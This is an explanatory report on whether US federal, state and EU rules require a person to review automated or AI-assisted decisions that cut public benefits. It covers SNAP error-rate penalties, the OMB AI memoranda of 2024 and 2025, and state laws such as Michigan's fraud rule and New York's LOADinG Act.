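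The bill is not yet law. Henderson (2026) reported on December 7 in *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years* that both chambers still had to pass the bill and that Senate leaders were considering attaching it to a government funding package due by December 11.

Supporters of contracting can point to short-staffed offices and slow decisions, and a well-trained contractor may review a case better than an overworked public employee. But contracting could also allow the company that sells a state its eligibility software to supply the people who check the results, and those people would have a reason to overlook mistakes. A ban on conflicts of interest might prevent this, depending on how it defined them. The current rule avoids the problem by leaving the decision to public employees.

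### The cost of a payment error

States also have a new financial reason to look for cases to correct. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the 2025 budget law, a state with a payment error rate of at least 6 percent must pay part of that cost, in most cases starting October 1, 2027. The state's share is 5 percent of benefits if its error rate is below 8 percent, 10 percent if the rate is at least 8 but below 10 percent, and 15 percent if it is 10 percent or higher.

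The *payment error rate* is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits paid. It was 10.62 percent nationally in fiscal 2025, or about $10.1 billion, Henderson reports. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said the figures showed that "state accountability is severely lacking in SNAP." A state with the average rate would fall into the most expensive bracket.

A small difference in the error rate near a threshold can cost a state a lot of money. A state that distributes $2 billion in benefits a year would owe $200 million with an error rate of 9.9 percent and $300 million with a rate of 10.1 percent. This gives states a strong incentive to buy software that finds likely errors before they pay benefits, or to give caseworkers more time to check cases. Either could also help recipients, because underpayments count toward the rate just as overpayments do.

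The SNAP cost-sharing formula does not count wrongful terminations. It uses the payment error rate, which comes from a sample of households that are receiving benefits, and excludes the *case and procedural error rate*. Reviewers calculate that second rate from a separate sample of cases that a state has denied, suspended or ended, and it also covers mistakes such as a defective notice.

Ruth's case shows why the separation matters. Suppose her state cannot tell whether she still works at the warehouse. If it keeps paying her and she still works there, a reviewer who draws her case will record an overpayment. If it closes her case and she has left the job, the reviewer has no payment to count as wrong. If it mistakenly reduced her benefits instead of ending them, the reviewer would record an underpayment. The formula therefore penalizes a state for underpaying an eligible household but not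 for wrongly closing its case.

This does not mean that states will deliberately cut off eligible people, since other duties discourage it. Under the U.S. Code, a state that learns it has wrongly ended someone's benefits must promptly restore them, and if its own unlawful practices caused the mistake, it must also take steps to prevent more such mistakes. But the state must first learn of the mistake, and a household that lost its benefits over an unanswered letter may never contest the decision.

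Higham (2026) reported in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* that the deal would postpone cost-sharing for states by two years, until fiscal 2030. The Senate committee's earlier bill offered a delay of only one year. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, described the two years as time "to reduce error rates". The deal would leave the incentive in place.

The way the government measures errors could also shape the software that states buy. A model trained only on payment reviews would learn from households still receiving benefits, and would have no examples of people whom the state had wrongly cut off. It might become good at finding overpayments but fail to detect the mistakes that its flags encourage caseworkers to make. FNS could raise this problem when a state applies to use such a model, because the application must explain how the model is expected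 to affect access to SNAP.

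## What did the White House require in 2024, and what changed in 2025?

SNAP law limits automation indirectly, by restricting who may decide a case. The White House has regulated AI directly in the federal government's own programs, through memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) set the rules under President Biden. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025).

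Both memos require human oversight of AI that has serious effects on people, but they let each agency decide what that oversight involves. Neither requires a person to confirm every cut before it takes effect. An agency can also cite human review as a reason that a system falls outside the strictest rules.

### What counted as rights-impacting AI

M-24-10 created a category called *rights-impacting AI*. A system belonged to it if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or entity, and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on certain interests. These included access to critical government services, such as healthcare, public housing and social services.

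OMB listed uses of AI that it presumed to be rights-impacting. For benefits, the list included decisions on eligibility for critical government services or the "revocation" of them, fraud detection, and penalties in benefit programs. The presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. A model that only gave a claims examiner a risk score could easily meet that test. Every agency had to appoint a senior official as chief AI officer, and only that officer could decide that a listed system was not rights-impacting, after a documented risk assessment of that system.

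Like USDA's framework, both memos exclude software that only follows rules people wrote, so they would not cover the match and the arithmetic that ended Ruth's food benefits. They probably don't cover Social Security's automatic SSI adjustments either, because those also appear to follow fixed rules.

### What agencies had to do in 2024

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices for rights-impacting AI or stop using it, although OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. They had to assess each system's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. They also had to train its operators to resist automation bias.

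OMB told agencies to identify any decisions "in which the AI is not permitted to act without additional human oversight". It let each agency choose those decisions and did not say that oversight meant reading each file. One agency could have had an examiner approve every termination, while another had a supervisor check a sample each week. But the provision's heading calls for oversight "as part of decisions or actions" that could significantly affect rights, so an agency would have had trouble justifying a system that let AI end benefits entirely on its own.

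Where nobody could intervene immediately, the agency needed a fail-safe to minimize the risk of significant harm. For benefits, the obvious fail-safe is to keep paying until a person has reviewed the case. OMB didn't say this explicitly, and its only example was a safety mechanism that has to act immediately.

Other duties concerned the person affected. Suppose a federal agency used AI to find that a veteran no longer qualified for his pension. The agency had to tell him that its use of AI had led to an adverse decision, how to contact the agency, and whether he could appeal. If he contested the decision, the agency had to provide "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate", where practicable. These duties did not require a person to review his case before the decision.

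He might also have avoided the AI from the start. Agencies had to offer a convenient way to opt out in favor of a human, where practicable, unless they used the AI solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. Without that exception, people committing fraud would opt out, but it also took the choice away from innocent people whom the system might wrongly accuse.

A chief AI officer could waive any minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or if offering it would impose undue hardship on the agency. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

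Agencies depended partly on contractors to meet these duties. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a Brookings study of federal AI inventories, found that contractors had helped develop 72 percent of the deployed systems for which agencies gave this information. An agency can't easily test a system or train its reviewers if the company that built it won't explain how it works.

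OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, gave agencies until November 1, 2024 to identify their contracts for rights-impacting AI, and until December 1 to bring those contracts into line with M-24-10. When an agency sought bids for a new system, it had to disclose, where practicable, that it planned a rights-impacting use. Vendors had to supply the information the agency needed to monitor the system. Agencies also had to consider asking for details such as the source of the training data, the system's accuracy for different demographic groups and its known limitations. The limitations would be especially useful to a claims examiner, because they suggest which mistakes to look for.

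### What changed in 2025

M-25-21 merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, *high-impact AI*. On the same day, OMB replaced the purchasing rules with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The table compares the duties that matter most for benefits.

| Duty | 2024 memos | 2025 memos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption for benefits | Covers AI that controls or significantly influences the outcome | Covers AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision | Reworded |
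| Human oversight | Identify decisions that AI may not make without more oversight | Ensure oversight "suitable" for the use | Reworded |
| Training | Must address automation bias | Must cover interpreting the output and managing risks | Reworded |
| Notice that AI led to an adverse decision | Required | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Human review after the decision | Where practicable | When appropriate | Reworded |
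| Opt-out in favor of a human | Where practicable, except for fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped as a general duty |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides, on stated grounds | Same officer, same main grounds | Kept |
| Contracts | Existing and new contracts must comply | New and renewed contracts must comply | Reworded |

The oversight duty now reads: "Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases." How much oversight that requires depends mostly on the word "suitable," which OMB doesn't define. Agencies no longer have to list the decisions that AI may not make alone. An agency could still conclude that ending a pension requires an examiner to read the file, but it could also accept weaker oversight.

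Agencies must give people affected by an AI-enabled decision "access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts", but only "when appropriate". They can use an existing appeals process, as they could under the 2024 memo. Most federal benefit programs already offer appeals, so this duty may not change much for recipients.

The memo doesn't require a person to approve each decision. In its passage on classification, OMB says a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action", which would make little sense if every high-impact decision needed a person's approval. Both memos also define AI to include fully autonomous systems.

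The loss of the notice duty could be the most important change for recipients, because people can ask for a review of an AI-enabled decision only if they know or guess that AI was involved. The veteran in the example would still receive whatever notice the law on his pension requires, but the agency would no longer have to tell him about the AI. He might then argue about his medical records when the real problem was how a model had summarized them.

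M-25-21 also exempts pilot programs from the minimum practices if they are of "limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer certifies them, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. Participants should be able to opt in or out "when possible". The 2024 memo had a narrower exception, mainly for testing under controlled conditions. A pilot can end real people's benefits, and how many pilots are exempt depends on how strictly agencies interpret the limits on scale and duration.

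The new purchasing memo still requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices. Vendors must also give agencies the access and time they need to test a system independently, with data the vendor cannot see. But the memo applies only to contracts that agencies solicited at least 180 days after its release, and to older contracts when agencies renew or extend them. The 2024 version also required agencies to fix existing contracts. So an agency with a long contract for a high-impact tool must follow M-25-21 when it uses the tool, but might not yet have a contractual right to the information it needs.

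### When is AI a "principal basis" for a decision?

Both sets of rules depend on the phrase "a principal basis", but neither main memo explains it. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases. If an examiner gives equal weight to a model's score and a doctor's report, both might qualify. However, a footnote in M-25-22 describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, which suggests that there can be only one. OMB says in the same footnote that it is using the definition in M-25-21, so M-25-21's wording should presumably prevail.

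In 2024, an agency had to presume that a benefits tool was rights-impacting if it significantly influenced the outcome, unless the chief AI officer found otherwise. The 2025 list of presumed uses covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision, which repeats the phrase used in the definition. Read literally, this is almost circular, because an agency would have to decide most of whether a tool meets the definition before it could presume that it does. Elsewhere, the memo requires agencies to document why a listed use does not meet the definition, which suggests that OMB meant the presumption to come first. Any "appropriate agency official" can now make that determination, but they must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can overrule them.

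The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has since interpreted "principal basis" for hiring. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) presumes that résumé screening is high-impact, but says the AI is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The justification for the decision then comes from the official's own review.

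OPM sets a fairly demanding standard for that review. It calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", so a signature is not enough. An official who uses AI to help screen applicants must examine the whole application and justify the decision from the documents in it. The agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials simply ratify what the AI produces, or if an official rejects someone for a stated reason that merely restates the AI's. A caseworker who read "$7,800" on her screen, compared it with the income limit and closed Ruth's case would fail this test, because she never checked the figure itself.

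OPM's guidance covers only hiring. OPM consulted OMB but says its own views are not official OMB determinations. Still, the same definition of high-impact AI covers both benefits and employment, so a benefits agency could make the same argument.

In their 2024 recommendations to states, USDA and HHS took a different view and counted tools that advise a caseworker. Their approach follows from the "significantly influence" test in M-24-10. It also avoids having to determine how independently each caseworker thinks, which is hard to tell from a case file. A worker who agrees with a recommendation may have reached the same conclusion on her own, or she may have read the recommendation first and looked for reasons to support it.

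### How review can take a system out of the rules

Suppose a federal agency buys a model that reads disability files and recommends which payments to end. If examiners mostly follow its recommendations, the model is high-impact, and the agency must test it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the examiners and offer human review to the people affected. If the examiners instead review every file independently, the agency can use OPM's reasoning to document that the model is not a principal basis for their decisions. M-25-21 then does not require those practices.

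This may be a good exchange for recipients, who get an examiner who has actually read their file. But an examiner might read every page in the first month, find that the model is nearly always right, and by the sixth month read only its summary. The model would then be high-impact by OPM's standard. The agency might not notice, because the exemption removes some of the checks that could reveal the change, including the memo's requirement to monitor the system.

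OPM anticipates part of this problem and wants agencies to check the accuracy of AI screening by sampling decisions, especially those that would eliminate an applicant. An agency that uses OPM's model form commits to reconsidering an exemption if an audit shows that the review is not working as described. M-25-21 does not set these conditions for an exemption, but it requires agencies to publish a summary of each exemption and the reasons for it.

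There is a good case for some exemption. Without one, an agency might need a full impact assessment for a search tool that helps an examiner find a medical report in a 900-page file. Such a tool could improve the examiner's review. The case is weaker for a tool that recommends an outcome, because the examiner may defer to the recommendation. OPM allows the exemption for both kinds of tool, including one that proposes which applicants to reject.

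Agencies use the exemption fairly often. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial database built from agencies' 2025 reports, counts 110 systems that agencies labeled as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact. Agencies labeled 445 others as high-impact, so they exempted roughly one system for every four they kept. Brookings compared systems that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had classified as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies justified the change by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these decisions may well have been correct, but outsiders can't easily check that reason because it depends on how agency staff use the system.

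### What agencies reported after the 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI, 16 months after the original deadline in M-24-10. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply by then. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

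The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave one of the fuller accounts. It completed the compliance sections of its inventory for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage, where the requirements don't yet apply. FedScoop's examples are medical, such as tools that help staff review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams. An error in one of these tools could seriously harm a patient, but it would not be an adverse action on a benefit. The VA's progress is therefore weak evidence of how well its staff review decisions to cut payments.

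The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicare and Medicaid, had not posted an update, and neither had the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system.

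Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document search tool that it did not classify as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because it is easier to reclassify a system. A waiver requires a decision by the chief AI officer, a report to OMB and a new certification every year, while any appropriate official can document that a system is not high-impact.

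Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure comes from the 2025 inventories, so it does not measure compliance after the April deadline. It also reflects only what agencies reported, and an agency might have tested a system but left the box blank. *Compliance Is Not Protection* (Okwei, 2026) cites Brookings as finding that the systems "lacked key risk safeguards", which is a stronger claim than the data support. But Okwei's broader argument, that an agency can follow every procedure and still treat people unfairly, doesn't depend on that figure.

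Social Security is a more relevant example for benefits than the VA's medical tools. According to Brookings, 17 of the Social Security Administration's reported AI uses, or 52 percent, support service delivery and benefits processing. That category could include both a tool that directs phone calls and one that helps an examiner decide whether someone is still disabled. Someone worried about wrongful cuts would want to know which of the 17 influence decisions and how often staff reject their mistakes. M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish how often staff do so, so even a complete inventory might not show whether human review works.

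M-25-21 was still the governing policy in late August 2026, when OPM told agencies to follow it wherever the two memos conflicted. Later documents have added to the purchasing rules. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new terms in contracts for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that further contract language from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, would take effect on October 19, 2026.

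### Why the memos don't cover state programs

OMB addresses its memoranda to the heads of federal departments and agencies, and M-25-21 states that it governs "only agencies' own use of AI" and does not create rights for the public. The legal definition of an agency for this purpose covers federal executive branch bodies but not states, and it expressly excludes the governments of the District of Columbia and the US territories.

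States decide who receives SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance, even though the federal government pays much of the cost. If Ruth's state used machine learning to choose which households to investigate, M-25-21 would not require the state to test the model or have a person review its results. The Social Security Administration, a federal agency, would have to follow the memo if it used a similar model for SSI.

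The memos do apply to AI that others use "on behalf of" a federal agency. This plainly includes a contractor that processes claims for the VA, but it would be a stretch to include a state, which runs SNAP under its own plan and makes its own decisions. It is less clear how the memos apply when a federal agency uses AI to search state records and sends the state a list of suspicious cases, because the state then decides whether to cut anyone's benefits. The definition of high-impact AI refers to "decisions or actions" without specifying whose, while the list of uses presumed to be high-impact refers to "an agency decision or action". A federal agency could argue that sending a list is not a decision about anyone's benefits.

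Federal agencies can still set conditions for the state programs they fund. FNS, for example, requires approval for AI in SNAP. But when USDA and HHS adapted the ideas in M-24-10 for state programs in 2024, they issued recommendations rather than requirements. A state legislature that wants a person to approve every benefit cut has to write that requirement itself.

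## Which states require a person to make the decision?

Michigan requires a person to make the decision, but only before its unemployment agency accuses someone of fraud. Arkansas requires public bodies to adopt policies that leave every final decision to a person, and Montana requires a public employee to review AI recommendations. New York has twice enacted language on human review, but repealed it both times before it took effect.

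### Michigan's rule on fraud

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting a computer program decide fraud cases by itself in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The legislature wrote the change into law the following year with Public Act 522, which passed the House 108 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2015).

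Section 62(f) of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* currently bars the agency from finding that a claimant intentionally lied or concealed something, and imposing a sanction for it, "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" in what the claimant or employer reported. An "employee or agent" of the agency must first "examine the facts and independently determine" that the claimant or employer is responsible for a willful or intentional violation.

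The section leaves the choice of reviewer fairly open. An "agent" could work for a contractor, whereas SNAP reserves such decisions for merit staff. The section also doesn't require reviewers to have any training. "The facts" is a loose term too, so the reviewer doesn't have to telephone the claimant or consult a second source. The Labor Department's guidance on unemployment insurance does require such checks.

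The reviewer has to decide specifically whether the claimant acted intentionally. Suppose a claimant reports $400 for the week he was paid, and his employer lists it under the week he earned it. The two records disagree although nobody lied. A reviewer who only confirmed the mismatch would not have determined that the claimant acted intentionally, so the agency could not lawfully accuse him of fraud on that basis.

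The word "solely" would be a weak safeguard without this duty, because almost any human contact with a case might satisfy it. Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 of the computer-flagged cases that the Michigan agency later had to re-examine.

The rule's scope is less clear. The sensible reading is that Section 62(f) applies only to fraud, where a finding cancels the claimant's benefit rights for the year, so it does not stop software from deciding that someone was ineligible for a given week. The text is broader. It requires a finding of willful conduct before the agency makes "a determination under this section", and Section 62 also governs overpayments that involve no dishonesty. Read literally, the rule would stop the agency from recovering any innocent overpayment. The legislature can hardly have meant that, since the same section explains when the agency must forgive such debts.

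The 2016 act also limited the evidence the agency could use. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) required weekly wage information from the employer before the agency could establish fraud based on unreported earnings. It also barred the agency from using "prorated quarterly wages" to reduce a weekly benefit, much as the Labor Department's guidance does. Evidence rules like these may protect claimants as much as the reviewer does, because an average can mislead even a conscientious reviewer.

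Amendments that took effect on July 17, 2026 left section 62(f) in place and added a check on debt collection. Before the agency tries to recover an overpayment, it must consider whether the claimant qualifies for a waiver because of an agency error, or because the claimant and the employer both supplied wrong wage information and the claimant did so innocently. It must then send the claimant its conclusion or say what information it still needs. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Law Changes*, collection cannot begin until the claimant has exhausted the right to contest a denied waiver. The new provision requires "the unemployment insurance agency" to review the claim and does not mention an employee, so software could arguably do the review. Section 62(f) would not allow that for a finding of fraud.

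### New York's old rule and its new ones

New York has a much broader rule, which does not mention computers. *Section 358-4.1* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations applies when a social services agency intends to deny, discontinue, suspend or reduce cash assistance, Medicaid or food stamps. The agency must review the intended action to determine whether it is correct "based upon available evidence" in the person's case record. If it is, the agency sends a notice.

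This rule might well have saved Ruth's benefits, because anyone who compared the dates in her file would have had reason to doubt that she still worked at the warehouse. But the regulation requires the agency to "review or cause to be reviewed" the action and does not specify who reviews it. Its drafters presumably had caseworkers in mind, but a state could argue that a program meets the requirement by comparing a match with the file.

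The rule also limits the review to evidence already in the record. Walter Barry, the Michigan man whose brother had given police Walter's name, would have needed a reviewer to look beyond a warrant with his name on it. If his letter from the police was in the file, a careful reviewer might have stopped the cut. Without the letter, the record would have supported the cut.

The New York State Assembly tried to regulate the software directly with its *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act* (2024), known as the LOADinG Act. The act barred state agencies from using automated decision-making systems to deliver public assistance benefits without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and have authority to change the decision. The act's definition of an automated system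 expressly included software that applies predefined rules, so it covered simple programs that federal AI policies leave out.

One weakness of the act as a protection against benefit cuts was its definition of public assistance benefits. The definition excluded federal programs, including those a state runs, which seems to leave out SNAP and Medicaid. The ban also covered any system with a material effect on a person's rights or welfare, and a lawyer for a SNAP recipient could have relied on that instead. But an agency would have replied that lawmakers had deliberately excluded federal programs.

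The act's other weakness was that it required people to review and control "the automated decision-making process", which could mean either reading each case before a cut or supervising the system and stepping in when something looks wrong. The supervisor who released Ruth's notice in a batch might have met the second, looser requirement if she had the training and the power to intervene.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's LOADinG Act in December 2024, and its human review requirement was due to take effect a year later. On February 14, 2025, she signed an amendment that deleted the requirement, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 822*, replaced it with a published list of the tools that agencies use for employment decisions and a public inventory of AI systems. The inventory covers AI that influences eligibility for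 government benefits, but not "basic automation" or simple rule-based programs. A recipient could learn from the inventory that an agency uses a model, but not whether a person had checked her case.

The legislature tried again the same year with the New York State Assembly's *A. 8295-D* (2025), which brought back the definition of meaningful human review and extended the rules to counties, cities and school districts. The bill required agencies to assess the impact of any tool used with human review as "permitted under" an earlier section, but that section only required agencies to publish a list of their tools. The bill therefore referred to a duty to review that it never clearly created.

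Hochul signed the Senate version of this bill on December 19, 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 7599* (2025). Another amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026), became law on February 13, 2026. It repealed the article containing the review language, which again had not yet taken effect.

One surviving part of the LOADinG Act may protect recipients indirectly. Until July 1, 2028, New York may not use AI to take over duties that its employees currently perform, and the 2026 law extends this ban to county and city workers. If a county caseworker now decides whether to end someone's food benefits, handing that decision to an AI system would arguably violate the ban. But the ban is meant to protect jobs, and it doesn't cover decisions made by simple rule-based software, which the definition of AI excludes.

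### What the 2025 laws demand

Several other states passed laws on government AI in 2025. The table sorts the state rules by how much they require a person to do, from most to least. Colorado's row describes its 2024 act as it stood before lawmakers revised it.

| State rule | What it demands | Technology covered |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, section 62(f) | A person must decide that a violation was intentional | Any computer-identified discrepancy |
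| Arkansas, Act 848 | Policies must leave any final decision to a person | AI, broadly defined |
| Montana, HB 178 | A trained public employee must review the result | Machine learning |
| New York, section 358-4.1 | The agency must check the intended action against the record | Any or none |
| Colorado, 2024 act | A person must review the decision on appeal, if feasible | High-risk AI |
| Kentucky, SB 4 | Review depends on the use and the risk; agencies must offer an appeal | Generative and high-risk AI |
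| Texas, 2025 laws | Agencies must disclose AI and follow state standards | AI |
| New York, amended LOADinG Act | The state must publish an inventory | AI, excluding simple rules |

Arkansas has the broadest wording. Under the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1958* (2025), which became Act 848, every public entity must adopt an AI policy that requires "an authorized human employee or designee to make any final decision". Public entities include the state's Department of Human Services, counties and schools. The act's definition of AI does not mention machine learning and may cover some rule-based software.

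The provision is poorly drafted, though. It requires a person to make any final decision "in the course of his or her employment", which fits a caseworker consulting a tool better than an overnight program that closes cases on its own. It also refers to whatever tool the employee recommends, when it presumably means whatever the tool recommends to the employee. The provision does not require the employee to check anything before deciding.

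The act also works only through the policies it requires public bodies to write. The University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture's *Analyzing County Government Implementation of Act 848 of 2025* (2026) examined 20 of the state's 75 counties, chosen at random, and found that only Benton County had adopted a policy by April 2026. It used a template from the counties' association. An attorney for another county told the researcher that the county had been busy with other issues. The study shows that a legislature can require a human decision without much changing locally in the first year, but it is weak evidence about how Arkansas decides benefit cases because it did not examine state agencies.

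Montana law requires human review directly, rather than through a policy. Under *HB 178* (2025), a "human in an appropriate responsible position" must review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges, and must be able to reject or change it. The reviewer must be a state officer or public employee with reasonable training in the uses and limitations of AI.

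Montana's rule would almost certainly apply to a model that recommended ending someone's Medicaid. It would not apply to Ruth's wage match, because the law defines AI as a "machine learning-based system". The law sets no deadline for the review. It most naturally means that an official reviews a recommendation before acting on it, but the text also covers AI that has already made a decision. It does not expressly require the agency to keep paying until the review is done, and it does not require the reviewer to examine the evidence behind the result.

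Kentucky leaves most of these choices to officials. The Kentucky Legislature's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee* created a committee to write policies that require human review "dependent on the use case and potential risk". The committee could require a caseworker to approve every AI-recommended termination or accept occasional checks. High-risk systems are those that play a substantial part in an important decision, but the legislature excluded tools that perform a "narrow procedural task". That exclusion might cover a program that only reads pay stubs into a case file, even if it misreads one.

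Kentucky has stricter disclosure rules. An agency must disclose when it uses AI to make or inform a decision about someone. If the AI makes the decision, the agency must also explain how the AI was used and how much people were involved in checking the decision, and it must offer a way to appeal. The statute does not specify that a person must hear the appeal, although benefit programs generally have their own hearing rules. Federal agencies had a similar duty to disclose adverse AI decisions until the White House dropped it in 2025.

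Texas relied mainly on disclosure and standards. Its House Bill 149 requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and bans government "social scoring". A companion measure, Senate Bill 1964, directs the state's information technology department to write a code of ethics and minimum standards for AI that makes or controls important decisions. The amount of human review a Texas recipient gets will depend more on those standards and the program's rules than on either statute.

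### Colorado promised an appeal to a person

Colorado took a different approach in 2024 with Senate Bill 24-205, which applied mostly to private companies. It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" on matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Someone who received an adverse decision was to get the main reasons and a chance to correct wrong personal data and to appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal would be against the person's interests, for example because delay could endanger their life.

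The act would have let an AI system make the first decision. A benefits recipient could have lost her payments and then asked for a person to review her file. That review would have added little to SNAP, where she can already request a hearing and keep her benefits while she waits. The statement of reasons and the right to correct data might have been more useful, because they could have shown her which record was wrong.

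It is unclear whether she could have used the act. Its list of consequential decisions included access to "an essential government service", which would seem to cover food or health benefits. But the duties fell on a "deployer", defined as a person doing business in Colorado. A contractor that ran an eligibility system for the state would probably have met that definition, but a state agency could have argued that administering public benefits is not doing business.

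Lawmakers postponed the act until June 30, 2026, and then cut it back before that date. In *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger writes that the act guaranteed notice, explanation and human review, and that Colorado "gutted its own law" within weeks of a federal lawsuit in April. He does not list what the legislature removed. By his timeline, nobody had yet been able to use the promised appeal.

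### Federal pressure on state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money and other discretionary grants from states whose AI laws the administration considers too onerous. In April 2026 the task force joined a company owned by Elon Musk in suing to strike down the Colorado act, according to The Contrarian, which reported that no court had ruled.

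The administration argued in the order that 50 different sets of rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate business beyond their borders. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

The complaint about conflicting rules has some merit for a company that sells one product nationwide, but less for benefits software, which a vendor must adapt to each state's programs anyway. The objection about false results applies to the duty to prevent discrimination, but not to the appeal to a person, because an official can correct a mistaken decision without anyone altering the model. Colorado could have dropped the duty to prevent discrimination and kept the appeal.

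Steiger argues that the states were "the only layer catching the errors", and that the federal government is restraining them while expanding its own use of automation. His main example is WISeR, a Medicare program that began in six states in January 2026. It uses AI to screen certain services before Medicare pays for them, and its contractors earn a share of the savings from denials. He wants Congress to set national protections that states could strengthen but not weaken.

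He is right that a contractor paid from denials has little reason to look for wrongful ones. But his account of the states is too generous. Indiana, Michigan and Arkansas themselves ran the systems whose failures he describes, and he says it took litigation to stop them. A state that wants to protect recipients has to restrain its own agencies, which is harder politically than regulating someone else's product.

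Laws of that kind may be less exposed to federal challenge. The December order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, but told them not to propose overriding rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. That exception seems to cover the mandates in Montana and Arkansas. Michigan's rule on fraud findings is even safer, because it concerns how a state agency decides its own cases and never mentions AI. However, the exception does not bind Congress. The White House also published a framework in March 2026 that gives national AI policy priority over state and local policy, according to the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture.

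Federal pressure cannot explain every retreat. New York deleted its first human review mandate ten months before the December order.

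## How do laws abroad distinguish a real human decision from a token one?

Montana requires an employee to review an AI recommendation, but its law doesn't define "review". European regulators have had to define it, because EU law generally prohibits important decisions that a computer makes alone. Without a definition, an agency could avoid the prohibition by having someone click "approve".

### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

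Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this as a prohibition in principle, so an agency can violate it even if nobody objects.

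There are three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or a law authorizes it and protects the person's rights. The last matters most for benefits, because a national parliament can pass such a law. That law must at least let people get human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. EU law therefore doesn't guarantee that an official will look at a case before benefits stop.

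The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), written by the EU's data protection regulators, explain when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article covers such decisions when they have legal effects, which include denying someone child or housing benefit. An agency can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply computer-generated profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider "all the relevant data".

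That last phrase requires more than most US rules do. A caseworker who ignored the date Ruth's warehouse job ended would not meet that standard. Article 22 could also cover the simple arithmetic in her case, since its wording isn't limited to AI.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, turns the guidelines into a checklist in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The checklist covers reviewers' independence as well as their authority and training. An agency that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, or limit how many results they can dispute. Reviewers also need access to facts the system did not use, and enough time for each case. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or 21 pages a minute.

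Much of this checklist is easier to audit than whether a reviewer really thought about a case. For example, an auditor can compare the number of cases with the hours available to review them.

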